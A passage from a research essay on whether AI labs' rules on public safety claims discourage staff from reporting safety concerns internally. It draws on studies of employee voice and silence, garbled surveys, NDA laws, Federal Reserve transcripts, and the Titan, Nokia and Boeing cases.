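The lower figure may not be the true one, because outside managers don't see everything a team does. They also gave very similar scores for learning and performance, so they may partly have been rating their general impression of the team. The association still holds when outsiders do the rating, but surveys without an outside rater deserve substantially less weight.

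### Approachable managers

Managers' openness may explain why people speak up more on some teams than on others. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* summarizes two studies of a restaurant chain that Detert and Burris published in 2007. In the first, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts answered questions about their general manager's behavior, their own sense of safety and how much they spoke up. The second followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Detert and Burris found that employees spoke up more under managers they considered open, and that employees' sense of safety helped explain why. The second study is the better test because its data weren't all collected on one day.

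A supervisor's openness may matter most to employees with little power. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes research by Morrison, See and Pan that included one survey of healthcare workers and another of employees in many industries. People who felt powerless relative to others at work kept more to themselves. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, this effect was much weaker among those who thought their supervisor was open to input.

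An open supervisor may not be enough to get employees to speak up when someone else makes the decision. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010) used 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational to examine how employees' views about speaking up are influenced by their direct supervisors and by "skip-level" leaders, who are at least one level above those supervisors. In an AI lab, the executive who approved a public safety claim is likely to be a skip-level leader for the researcher who doubts it. That researcher may trust their supervisor completely and still worry about where the report will go next.

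Good relationships with leaders can also discourage people from speaking up. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) expected employees on good terms with their leader to send more information about threats, but found that they sent less. Some may not have wanted to spoil a relationship they valued. A research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that he stayed quiet because a partner at his firm gave him access to a lot of information and he didn't want to offend the partner. In a lab, the people closest to the leadership may therefore have the best chance of being heard but also the most to lose by passing on bad news.

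### Plenty of suggestions, little bad news

An employee who raises a concern is, by definition, not withholding it, but over a year one employee can both raise and withhold more concerns than another. For example, one might raise thirty concerns and withhold ten, while a colleague who notices very little raises two and withholds none.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only -.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding). How often people speak up therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. Psych Safety's summary of the article, which has the same title, reports that the analysis covered 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice but only about 12,500 for silence.

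Voice and silence also had different main predictors. Sherf and colleagues compared psychological safety with perceived impact, the belief that speaking up is likely to change something. Their model predicted only part of the variation between people. Within that part, impact accounted for 67% of the differences in voice and safety for 28%, while safety accounted for 85% of the differences in silence and impact for 11%. Drawing on research on motivation, Sherf and colleagues suggest that people speak up mainly to achieve something and stay silent mainly to avoid harm, and that these separate motives can both be strong in the same person.

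They then surveyed people repeatedly over six months to check the direction of causation. How much people spoke up or held back did not predict how safe or influential they felt later. This counts against the reverse explanation, which the chemical company study could not rule out. The evidence is still largely self-reported.

The model of a single report shows how a company could get many more suggestions without hearing about its hazards. In this example, which uses the same invented values (B = 100, C = 200 and k = 5), an employee has ten ideas for better tools and two test results that contradict a public safety claim. The employee puts the chance of punishment at 5% for reporting an idea and 20% for reporting a test result. The employee first sees a 10% chance that anyone will act on either kind of report, but this chance rises to 30% after the company starts a well-run suggestion program.

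| | Value of being heard, before | Value of being heard, after | Cost of speaking | Decision after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each idea for better tools | 10 | 30 | 15 | Speaks |
| Each contradictory test result | 10 | 30 | 45 | Stays silent |

The company now receives ten suggestions from an employee who used to offer none, and its managers could reasonably conclude that people feel free to speak. But the managers still haven't heard about either test result. To hear about both, the company would have to raise the chance of action above 45% or lower the employee's estimate of the chance of punishment to below 12.5%.

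Many surveys would miss this problem, because the standard voice scale, which Morrison and colleagues also used, doesn't separate new ideas from warnings. Psych Safety, summarizing a later review by Morrison, notes that raising a problem increases the speaker's anxiety, while offering an idea increases pride. A company that wants to know about withheld warnings has to ask about them specifically.

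These results complicate both the suppression and the leverage views. A precise public promise could give employees leverage without making complaints any safer, so some people would start quoting the promise while others kept hiding evidence that the company had broken it. Strict messaging rules could also increase silence on sensitive subjects while the total number of concerns people raise hardly changes.

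Hospital surveys also suggest that responding to reports encourages people to make them. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* analyzed answers from about 6,000 staff and found that how often they said errors were reported had a correlation of .378 with feedback and communication about errors, but only .116 with a non-punitive response to errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarizes a study of a US government database of hospital surveys, which likewise found that error feedback and organizational learning were most strongly associated with perceptions of frequent reporting. Both analyses measure how often staff think people report errors, not how many reports people made or how many errors they hid. The findings give a lab a reason to tell the researcher what happened to the one-in-five result, but they don't show that protection from punishment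 is unimportant.

### Companies that don't mean what they say

The studies described so far are about how managers receive bad news. Safety messaging could also lead employees to stop objecting because they no longer think the company cares whether its statements are true.

A 2026 survey by Croucher and colleagues asked 424 US employees about "bullshit" in their organizations. Psych Safety's *The Relationship Between Organizational Dissent and Organizational Bullshit* explains that the survey used the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by people who, unlike liars, don't care what is true. The employees rated their organization's disregard for the truth, its use of empty language and their boss's part in it. Those who gave worse ratings expressed less dissent, and the three ratings together accounted for half of the differences in dissent between employees. The proposed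 reason is futility rather than fear, since there is little point in correcting a statement if the person who made it never cared whether it was accurate.

In AI labs, this would mean that vague or careless safety claims can discourage dissent even where nobody is afraid. It also fits the idea that employees give up when a company decouples its promises from its practice. But half is probably too high, because employees rated both their organization and their own dissent. If outside ratings reduced it by the same proportion as in Edmondson's furniture company, it would be a little over a quarter. Causation could also run the other way, since people who have given up objecting for some other reason may become more cynical about what they hear. According to Psych Safety, this was the first attempt to connect the two subjects, so the evidence rests heavily on one survey. Its three ratings also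 don't separate what a company says to the public from what it says to staff.

Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study that measured the gap between words and actions more directly. Hannes Leroy and colleagues surveyed 54 Belgian nursing teams in four hospitals about whether head nurses' actions matched what they told staff about safety, then examined the reporting of patient errors six months later. Deirdre McCaughey, one of the study's lead authors, said in *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* (2013) that when leaders do what they say, nurses don't feel caught between following safety protocols and admitting that somebody broke them.

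An AI lab's public safety claims can put the researcher in a similar conflict. The Belgian results suggest that the researcher will watch how leaders respond when someone reports a failure. However, a head nurse speaks to a small team that can watch her work every day, whereas employees of a large lab can rarely watch its executives this closely.

*Workplace Freedom of Speech and Organisational Dissent Strategies in Ghana* (2026) examines how freedom of speech at work relates to dissent, and whether the relationship depends on how long someone has worked there. An employee who can criticize a product in any meeting may still need permission to mention it at a conference, so a survey about centralized messaging would need separate questions about speaking at work and speaking publicly about work. It would also need to ask whether the last concern an employee withheld contradicted something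 the company had said in public.

### Exhaustion, and the people who have left

Work pressure could produce many of the same survey results as strict messaging. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found that people with more burnout tended to withhold concerns more and speak up less, with an overall correlation of .36. In the meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues, burnout was much more strongly related to silence than to voice. Holding back concerns may wear people out, or exhausted people may lack the energy to raise them, which would fit the common-cause view. A survey of a lab should therefore measure workload and exhaustion as well as attitudes to the messaging rules.

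An average score may also conceal divisions within a technology company. Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck (2026), in *Speaking up, falling silent*, studied how voice and silence contributed to a toxic culture in one technology company, particularly where gender and occupational role intersected. They argue that employees came to share beliefs about whose knowledge "counts" and whose voices were legitimate. Employees of an AI lab might similarly believe that product engineers understand a model better than the people who test its safeguards. The testers could then be silent for reasons that a company-wide survey would barely detect.

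Surveys of current staff also miss everyone who has already given up and left. Suppose four members of a team of ten rate its safety at 2 out of 7 and the other six rate it at 5. The average is 3.8. If the four resign, the average rises to 5, although nobody who remains feels any safer. A woman at an internet consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues that everybody knew about a problem there, people didn't speak up, and many quit. The next staff survey at Google would likewise miss the employee who resigned over the Pentagon deal.

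Current employees may also decline to answer. In the Indian chemical company, 14 of the 56 work groups did not take part. Within the groups that did, the people who answered had been at the company for an average of five years, compared with four for those who didn't. This small difference is consistent with newer and less secure employees being harder to reach. An outside organization surveying an AI lab would also have to persuade employees that their answers didn't violate their confidentiality agreements.

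Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would have difficulty showing whether employees withhold more at labs with stricter messaging rules. Responses from 10,000 employees at five labs would give a good estimate of how much people withhold at each lab, but would provide only five sets of rules to compare. With five labs, the correlation between strict rules and silence would have to be about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and a single unusual lab could produce or eliminate that correlation.

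## Experiments and natural experiments on speaking up

Surveys can show that silence goes together with fear, exhaustion or a distant manager, but they rarely show which of these causes it. An experiment changes one condition for some people but not others, and a natural experiment uses a law or event that happened to do the same. No known experiment has tested how tightening a company's rules on public safety claims affects internal reporting. The closest studies examine a related change in how easily someone could trace a report, how managers talk to their staff, what employees may legally tell outsiders, or whether outsiders will later read what people said in a meeting.

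### What people think they would do

In an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), an experimenter asked 149 people to write an enthusiastic message recommending a study of sensory deprivation, without mentioning its harmful effects. They could write it, refuse, or report the experimenter to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and dropping it in a mailbox. Of the 149, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter. The researchers also asked 138 other people what they would do, and only 4% said they would write the message.

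Participants were asked to produce misleading publicity about a hazard, which is closer to drafting a one-sided safety statement than the tasks in most obedience experiments are. But unlike lab employees, they had no job to lose and no colleagues to consult, and it is hard to say whether those differences would make reporting more or less common in a lab. The experiment also didn't compare different rules about what people may say, so it can't show whether message discipline matters.

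The study is more useful as a warning about method. If a lab asks its staff whether they would report a safety problem, their answers will probably be reassuring but a poor guide to what they would do. Hiring people of good character may not solve the problem either, since the researchers found no significant differences in personal characteristics between those who obeyed, refused and reported. But only 13 or 14 people reported, so the researchers could have missed fairly large differences.

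### Hiding real complaints among false ones

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to protect people who complain. The researchers worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned workers from two factories and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers had randomly assigned the 2,143 workers in the analysis to an ordinary survey or to one that used "hard garbling".

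Hard garbling deliberately records some false complaints. The system always records a worker's yes as a yes, and it records a no as a yes one time in five. The interviewer explains this beforehand and promises workers that if they say yes, they won't be the only ones recorded as doing so.

Suppose 1,000 workers take part and 60 of them answer yes.

| Worker's answer | Workers | Recorded as yes | Recorded as no |
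|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| No | 940 | 188 | 752 |
| Total | 1,000 | 248 | 752 |

A supervisor who got hold of the records would find 248 complaints, of which only 60, or 24%, came from workers who had actually complained. Anyone who retaliated against a name on the list would pick the wrong person about three times out of four. But the researchers can still work out the true rate:

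share who answered yes = (recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8

Here that is (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.06, or 6%. The formula subtracts 0.2 because a fifth of the records would be yes even if nobody complained. It divides by 0.8 because a fifth of the workers who did complain would have been recorded as yes anyway.

The protection is weaker where complaints are common. If 300 of the 1,000 workers answered yes, the system would add 140 false complaints, and 68% of the recorded complaints would be real.

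In an older method, randomized response, respondents roll a die in private and answer yes on certain numbers regardless of the truth. The method depends on their cooperation, and frightened people often answer no whatever they roll. If enough do, a recorded yes becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this problem because false complaints appear even if every worker answers no.

Chance can still distort the estimate. If 100 workers all answer no, random garbling might easily produce 16 or 24 false complaints instead of 20. Boudreau and colleagues therefore garbled exactly two in every ten responses. This makes the estimate more precise but gives workers a little less protection, because anyone who knows the method and sees three complaints in a group of ten can tell that at least one is real.

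Garbling revealed considerably more harassment than the ordinary survey did, and the ordinary survey revealed more than workers had told the company.

| Supervisor's behavior | Told the company | Told the ordinary survey | Told the garbled survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The company's own channels would have picked up about a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment that the garbled survey found, and about a sixth of the physical harassment. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, garbling raised each reported rate by four to five percentage points. They also tried having interviewers chat about family and hobbies, and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither clearly increased reporting by itself.

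Confusion about garbling probably doesn't explain why workers said yes more often. About 9% got at least one of two questions about the method wrong, but when the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as no, garbling still raised the three rates by 3.6 to 3.8 points. The script's general assurance that reporting was safe probably doesn't explain the increase either. If it did, workers should also have been franker about whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, which interviewers asked everyone without garbling, but they weren't. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the question open, and suggest a follow-up in which interviewers read the same script but garble only one answer in a hundred.

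Garbling could also encourage false accusations. Workers with enough schooling to become supervisors would gain most from discrediting a supervisor, but garbling had no consistently larger effect on them than on other workers. But complaints in this survey only changed an overall figure that went to senior managers, so workers had less reason to lie than they would if complaints could block a supervisor's promotion.

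The experiment is good evidence that fear of being identified causes silence. In the earlier formula for a single report, garbling lowered q, the chance of punishment, but the survey gave workers no new reason to think anyone would act on their complaint. This fits the finding by Sherf and colleagues that safety explains what people withhold better than perceived impact does. The effect may differ in size for AI researchers, who have more schooling and usually better alternatives than garment workers, and who would be reporting a fault in a product rather than harm to themselves.

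Garbling also works only for yes-or-no questions. The researcher who got the model to help with a cyberattack in one case out of five would need to hand over the prompts and results, which might identify who ran the test. A lab could use garbling to learn how many people are withholding a concern, but would need another way to find out what the concerns are.

In 72% of the teams, at least one surveyed worker had received threats, but only 17% of those teams had a second such worker. A company that waited for two complaints before acting would have missed most of the cases. A lab that waited for a second report could also miss a fault, because perhaps only one person has run the test that exposes it.

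### Meetings about the employee

Managers can change how safe people feel. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes a randomized trial with over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees at a global healthcare company, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* identifies as Sandoz, a division of Novartis. The researchers encouraged managers to hold frequent one-to-one meetings with their staff, and randomly assigned some to focus on employees' individual needs and aspirations and others to focus on employees' tasks. In a later version of the paper, Castro and colleagues report that focusing on employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety.

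Surveys had not shown whether good managers make people feel safe or confident teams rate their managers well. This trial assigned the meetings at random, so it supports the first explanation. All the teams worked for one company, so a manager can apparently make people feel safer without any change in what the company lets people say publicly.

However, employees can feel safer without passing on more bad news. Someone who has just had a kind conversation about career plans may still not want to contradict a claim approved by an executive two levels up. If a lab improved its one-to-one meetings in the same quarter as it tightened its messaging rules, the effects could cancel out, and the rules would appear to have had no effect.

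### What happened when states loosened gag rules

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites research finding that 57% of US workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Many of these agreements cover far more than trade secrets. After the #MeToo movement drew attention to NDAs that had concealed sexual harassment, three states stopped employers from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's was the broadest because it covered every kind of unlawful act at work and applied to agreements employees had already signed. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

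Sockin and colleagues examined what employees then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously review their employers. They relied on NDAs being much more common in some industries than in others. In construction 41% of workers had one, compared with 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Comparing California before and after its law, or California with Texas, would also have captured the effects of other measures against harassment that California passed at the same time.

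The method is called triple differences. As an invented example, suppose that after a state loosens its rules, average ratings fall by 0.15 stars in an industry where 70% of workers have NDAs and by 0.05 stars in one where 40% do, a difference of 0.10 stars. Over the same period, in states that kept their rules, ratings fall by 0.02 stars more in the first industry than in the second. Subtracting this leaves 0.08 stars as the effect of the law for a 30-point difference in NDA use. For a typical industry, where about 60% of workers have NDAs, the effect would be twice that, or 0.16 stars.

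The actual result was also about 0.16 stars, or nearly 5% of the average rating. Employees wrote 8% more about the disadvantages of working at a company and no more about the advantages. The share of reviews that mentioned harassment rose by 22% from a base of 1.9%, or roughly four more reviews in every thousand. Among people who left negative reviews, the share who concealed their job title fell by about a fifth, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

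Sockin and colleagues published a new version of the study in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports its results, including a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

Complaints to public authorities may have increased too. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%. This estimate is less reliable than the one for reviews because the data don't distinguish between industries, and women's complaints had already risen the year before the laws took effect. Workplace inspections prompted by safety complaints rose by an estimated 43%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the COVID-19 pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

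News coverage could explain some of the increase in negative reviews. Articles about NDAs peaked in the three states in the year before the laws took effect, and many employees may have learned from the news that they could speak, or felt that it was time to. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for two years of earlier coverage, the estimated fall in ratings shrank by 20%. They also knew only how common NDAs were in each reviewer's industry, not which reviewers had signed one.

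Worsening conditions probably don't explain why employees' reviews became more negative after states limited NDAs. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, finds that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after the limits. If so, employees were probably disclosing problems they would previously have hidden. The improvement also suggests that employers fix problems when they expect outsiders to find out about them.

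Journalists also learned more after states weakened NDAs. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) finds that the business press then published more about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and in a more negative tone. The increase was concentrated among companies with many employees and high media visibility, and the largest AI labs are highly visible.

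Companies can also respond to this risk in ways lawmakers didn't intend. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, conclude that laws weakening NDAs made startups see more legal risk and hire fewer women, although these startups also promoted more women and lost more male managers. An AI lab facing similar legal risk might show worrying test results to fewer people.

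All of this concerns what outsiders learned. The reviews contained more advice to management, by 3% in the 2022 paper and 6% in the published one, but employees gave it on a public website. None of the studies counted what employees told their own managers. Employees who are free to take concerns outside the company might stop using internal channels, or their managers might listen more carefully because they know employees have an alternative. The laws protect disclosures of unlawful conduct, but a model that sometimes helps with cyberattacks after its maker has said it won't isn't necessarily unlawful.

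### When a private meeting acquired readers

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later decided to publish all future ones after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody outside would ever know with what they said once they expected the public to read it.

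Greenspan had warned Congress that if members had to worry about publication while testing half-formed ideas on one another, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". This is the theory of protected candor, though Greenspan had an obvious interest in keeping his meetings private.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the episode as a natural experiment. They built a model comparing the incentives to dissent in public and in private for members who care about their future careers, and tested it on a new dataset of the committee's deliberations. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, summarize their finding that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chair.

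Hansen and colleagues argue that comparing the committee before and after 1993 isn't enough to show the effect of publicity, because the economy changed too. A committee may argue less because the right interest rate has become more obvious. They therefore compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings, since both groups faced the same economy. Outsiders know little about a newcomer's ability, so each published remark should affect a newcomer's reputation more than a veteran's. If publicity changes behavior because members are concerned about their careers, newcomers should change the most.

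They counted the words, questions and numbers in what members said, and used a program to sort the text into topics. In each meeting's discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics after 1993 than veterans did. In the more spontaneous discussion of what to do about interest rates, newcomers interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Overall, the meetings became more scripted and less interactive.

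Publicity therefore seems to have made newcomers both better prepared and more conformist. To find out which mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others later discussed. Newcomers became more influential, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

That conclusion is weaker than the finding about dissent. A newcomer who brings good employment figures may well influence what the chair talks about, but this doesn't show that anybody told the chair he was wrong. More data may make up for less argument when a meeting is meant to pool information about the economy. In a meeting about whether to release a model, though, one missing objection could matter more than a lot of extra data.

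Comparing newcomers with veterans also misses any increase in caution that both groups shared, because it measures only how much more cautious the newcomers became than the veterans. Members may also have continued to disagree before the meeting, over lunch or by telephone, in conversations that were not transcribed. The committee would then have lost less dissent than the transcripts suggest, although anyone left out of those conversations would not have heard the arguments.

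### Choosing to speak and being overheard

Looser gag rules led employees to reveal more, while publishing a committee's debates led its members to dissent less. These results are compatible, partly because the NDA studies measure what reaches outsiders and the central bank studies measure what colleagues tell one another. Openness could lead employees at the same company to tell outsiders more and one another less.

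The two cases also differ in how much control the speaker has. The state laws let employees reach an additional audience if they wanted to, and an employee who writes a Glassdoor review decides what to include and whether to give a job title. Committee members had no such choice after 1993, because anything they said in a meeting would eventually appear in the transcripts under their names. In both cases people said more when speaking carried less personal risk, as the garment workers did when garbling protected them.

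Sometimes the two kinds of openness conflict, because one employee's freedom to speak can expose another employee. Suppose ten people attend a safety review and each has a 5% chance of repeating outside what a colleague said there. The chance that at least one does is 40%. A junior engineer who knows this may keep quiet, even though the engineer would benefit from looser rules. A lab could reduce the problem by letting employees disclose a hazard while forbidding them to reveal who argued what.

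The Federal Reserve's experience is the best evidence so far for protected candor, but publishing named transcripts is far more drastic than letting researchers write papers or answer a reporter's questions. The Fed case also cannot show how a boss's presence affects candor, because Greenspan attended the meetings both before and after 1993.

Each study resembles an AI lab in some respects.

| Study | Like an AI lab | Unlike an AI lab |
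|---|---|---|
| Unethical request | Someone in authority wants a message that leaves out a hazard | No career at stake, no technical evidence |
| Garment workers | Supervisors can retaliate, and often only one person knows | The complaint is personal and fits a yes-or-no question |
| One-to-one meetings | A large company with many teams under common rules | The trial targeted a feeling of safety, with no particular hazard to report |
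| State NDA laws | Broad contracts and a company that cares about its reputation | The laws cover unlawful conduct, and the disclosures go to outsiders |
| Central bank transcripts | Experts with careers to protect, debating decisions under uncertainty | A small official committee, with publication certain but five years away |

The central bank is probably the closest match for a release meeting among senior staff. The garment workers may be a closer match for a junior researcher deciding whether to tell a manager about a bad result, because both have a superior who can make their lives difficult.

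### A test inside a lab

A lab could test the effect of message discipline without waiting for a new law. Most companies remind their staff from time to time what they may say publicly. Suppose a lab with 1,000 technical employees in 100 teams sends this reminder to 50 randomly chosen teams now and to the other 50 three months later. At the end of the three months, an outside survey organization asks all the employees whether they have held back a safety concern from everyone at the company who could act on it. It also asks whether any such concern contradicted the company's public statements. Both questions use hard garbling.

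If the suppression view is right, employees in teams that received the reminder should withhold more concerns than those in teams that did not, mainly concerns that contradict public claims. If a common cause such as commercial pressure explains the silence, both groups should withhold about the same amount, since random selection gives them similar deadlines and managers.

The following quarter, the lab could test a remedy by telling half the teams, in a second message, that the rules apply only to outside speech, that the company wants to see evidence against its own claims, and that a named person has the authority to correct those claims. If withholding falls in those teams, part of the problem was that employees had misunderstood how far the rules went.

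The survey would detect only fairly large effects. Suppose 10% of one group and 15% of the other are withholding a concern. With 500 people in each group and purely random garbling, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points, so the lab could easily miss the five-point difference. Fixing the number of false answers in advance, as Boudreau and colleagues did, would reduce the margin to a little under five points. Both margins would be wider in practice, because members of a team tend to behave alike. To detect smaller effects, several labs could pool their results, or one lab could repeat the test over a few years.

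Planted test results would measure risk reporting without relying on honest survey answers. If the lab's leadership agreed, outside testers could plant equally serious failures in the results that teams receive, half of them contradicting a public claim, and count how many reach the person responsible within two weeks. If teams pass on 14 of 20 ordinary failures but only 8 of 20 that contradict a claim, suppression looks likely, although the sample would be too small to meet the usual statistical standard. The same proportions in a larger sample, 35 of 50 and 20 of 50, would meet it. The leverage view predicts that teams would pass on more of the failures that contradict a claim. The testers would have to reveal every planted failure before it could affect a real decision.

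To test protected candor, the lab could vary the notes of its safety reviews. For a random selection of reviews, the notes would name each speaker and go to the whole company. For the rest, they would record the arguments without names and go only to those present. An observer would count both the objections and the new test results that people brought, since the central bank studies suggest that publicity could reduce objections and increase new results. The survey would ask whether people had raised an objection privately beforehand, in case the argument had taken place outside the review.

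Delaying a reminder that the lab would send anyway adds little risk. But if the reminder does silence people, it may hide a real hazard, so outside testers should rerun important safety tests throughout the experiment. Employees will also talk across teams, so those still waiting for the reminder may hear about it early. This would make the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller than it is.

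A single email also can't reproduce the effect of years of message discipline. If employees already assume that bad results are unwelcome inside the lab as well as in public, another reminder may change nothing, and the lab could wrongly conclude that its rules are harmless. The second message is more informative in such a lab because it tries to undo that assumption. The labs that agree to a test will probably be those whose leaders are least afraid of what it might find, so even a well-run test may underestimate how much people withhold at other labs.

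## Investigations of accidents and corporate failures

Accident investigators can often compel witnesses to testify and can read internal e-mails, so they can compare what an organization told the public with what its staff knew at the time.

Four well-documented cases allow this comparison. OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard. NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Boeing came under review after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Nokia lost the smartphone market, and researchers traced in unusual detail how bad news failed to reach its leaders. All four organizations gave outsiders a reassuring account, and some of their staff knew of problems that it left out. It is less clear whether the reassuring account helped keep those staff quiet.

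### The crack in the first Titan

In January 2018 OceanGate's operations director, David Lochridge, inspected the new submersible before its first crewed dives. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he argued for more testing of the carbon fiber hull in a two-hour meeting with the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other managers. Rush recorded the meeting, and a transcript is among the exhibits on the Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page. Four days later OceanGate fired Lochridge, on the grounds that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull.

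Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency that OceanGate had retaliated against him. The company sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken a confidentiality agreement by giving the agency information. The agency had a backlog and never started its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December. OceanGate used a contract to punish a report to a regulator, but the original dispute was about whether the hull was safe, not about the company's public statements.

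The same month, Rush took the submersible down alone to 3,939 meters. OceanGate announced in a blog post that the dive had "completely validate[d]" its engineering. Acoustic sensors monitoring the hull for damage had each recorded 153 events. The system's display typically turned red above 50.

In May 2019 a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long in the hull of OceanGate's submersible. He reported it immediately, and the director of engineering told the chief operating officer that nobody could safely repair it. In a June letter, the company told customers that it had postponed that summer's expedition because the operator of its support ship had withdrawn. The letter described OceanGate as "very open about our testing" and didn't mention the crack. A former intern told investigators that the company had instructed employees to keep the crack secret. In July OceanGate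 fired the director of engineering, who had refused that spring to approve the dives to the Titanic.

The pilot's internal report of the crack got through before the misleading public account, so secrecy could not have stopped it. Secrecy did keep the news from customers and authorities who might have asked how OceanGate would test the next hull. The theory of protected candor has a similar weakness, because managers have less reason to act on a concern if outsiders will never hear about it.

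The Coast Guard found that OceanGate later discouraged employees and contractors from raising safety concerns by firing senior staff and threatening more firings, and it lists this among eight primary causes of the accident. It lists Rush's public claims that the Titan was indestructible separately, as a contributing cause, because they gave passengers and regulators a false sense of safety. The investigators come closest to connecting these claims with the silencing of staff when they conclude that Rush's overconfidence influenced the staff and created an environment where people ignored or played down concerns. They don't distinguish the effect of his public claims from that of what he told employees in person.

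The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigated the implosion. Its report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), identifies an inadequate engineering process as the probable cause, and weak regulation and a flawed analysis of the sensor data as contributing causes. It does not list the silencing of employees as a cause. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate didn't know the second hull was damaged after a dive in July 2022, while the Coast Guard considers it possible that someone willfully ignored the readings. If the NTSB is right, nobody was withholding a warning about the data, because nobody had understood it. The company had no director of engineering by 2023, so it may have lost the people who would have noticed the damage.

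### Reassurance at Nokia

*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) describes how Nokia went from selling half the world's smartphones in 2007 to abandoning its own software a few years later. It draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. Middle managers knew that the software was running late and often didn't report it. One said a supervisor had him move the data points on a chart before executives saw it. Another said his unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to admit to one first.

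Employees kept quiet mostly because they feared their superiors. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Managers who said a deadline was impossible could lose responsibilities to someone who promised to meet it. Many employees also suspected the company read their e-mails, so they kept their real opinions out of writing.

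Public statements played a smaller and less obvious part. Nokia's top managers were privately alarmed by the iPhone, and one said his hair stood on end when he heard that the phone would run Apple's computer operating system. In public, the chief executive said that nothing Apple had shown required Nokia to change its thinking, and in 2008 he said that Nokia was ahead of Google. Another top manager explained that he couldn't publicly call Nokia's operating system inferior, because sales would suffer and the staff had to keep faith in it.

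Vuori and Huy conclude that this public confidence made middle managers less afraid of competitors, so they saw little need for an unpleasant argument with their bosses about a problem that didn't seem critical. Strong sales figures had the same effect, as did the managers' habit of comparing Nokia's future phones with competitors' existing ones.

The public message misinformed employees about how serious the problem was, which can silence them without suppression. In the earlier formula for a single report, this lowers B, the benefit of being heard. If reassuring publicity cuts B from 100 to 80 and the other starting values stay the same, p · B falls from 30 to 24, just below the 25 on the other side. The employee then stays silent, even though the chance of punishment hasn't changed.

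Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab who has read that the company's safeguards are robust might treat one bad test result as an anomaly, particularly if the engineer works on another part of the model and knows nothing else about the safeguards.

### Boeing's safety campaign and its staff

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing emphasized safety in its messages to shareholders, customers and employees. Its April 2022 policy called safety its "top priority", and its chairman told shareholders in 2023 that safety "remains paramount." Congress ordered an expert panel to examine whether the company's practices supported such statements. The panel held more than 250 interviews and reviewed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents for its *Expert Panel Review Report*, which it delivered to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2024.

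The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company. Many employees couldn't explain Boeing's safety culture program or its purpose, and employees in every kind of role doubted that it would last. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the 2022 annual incentive award for executives.

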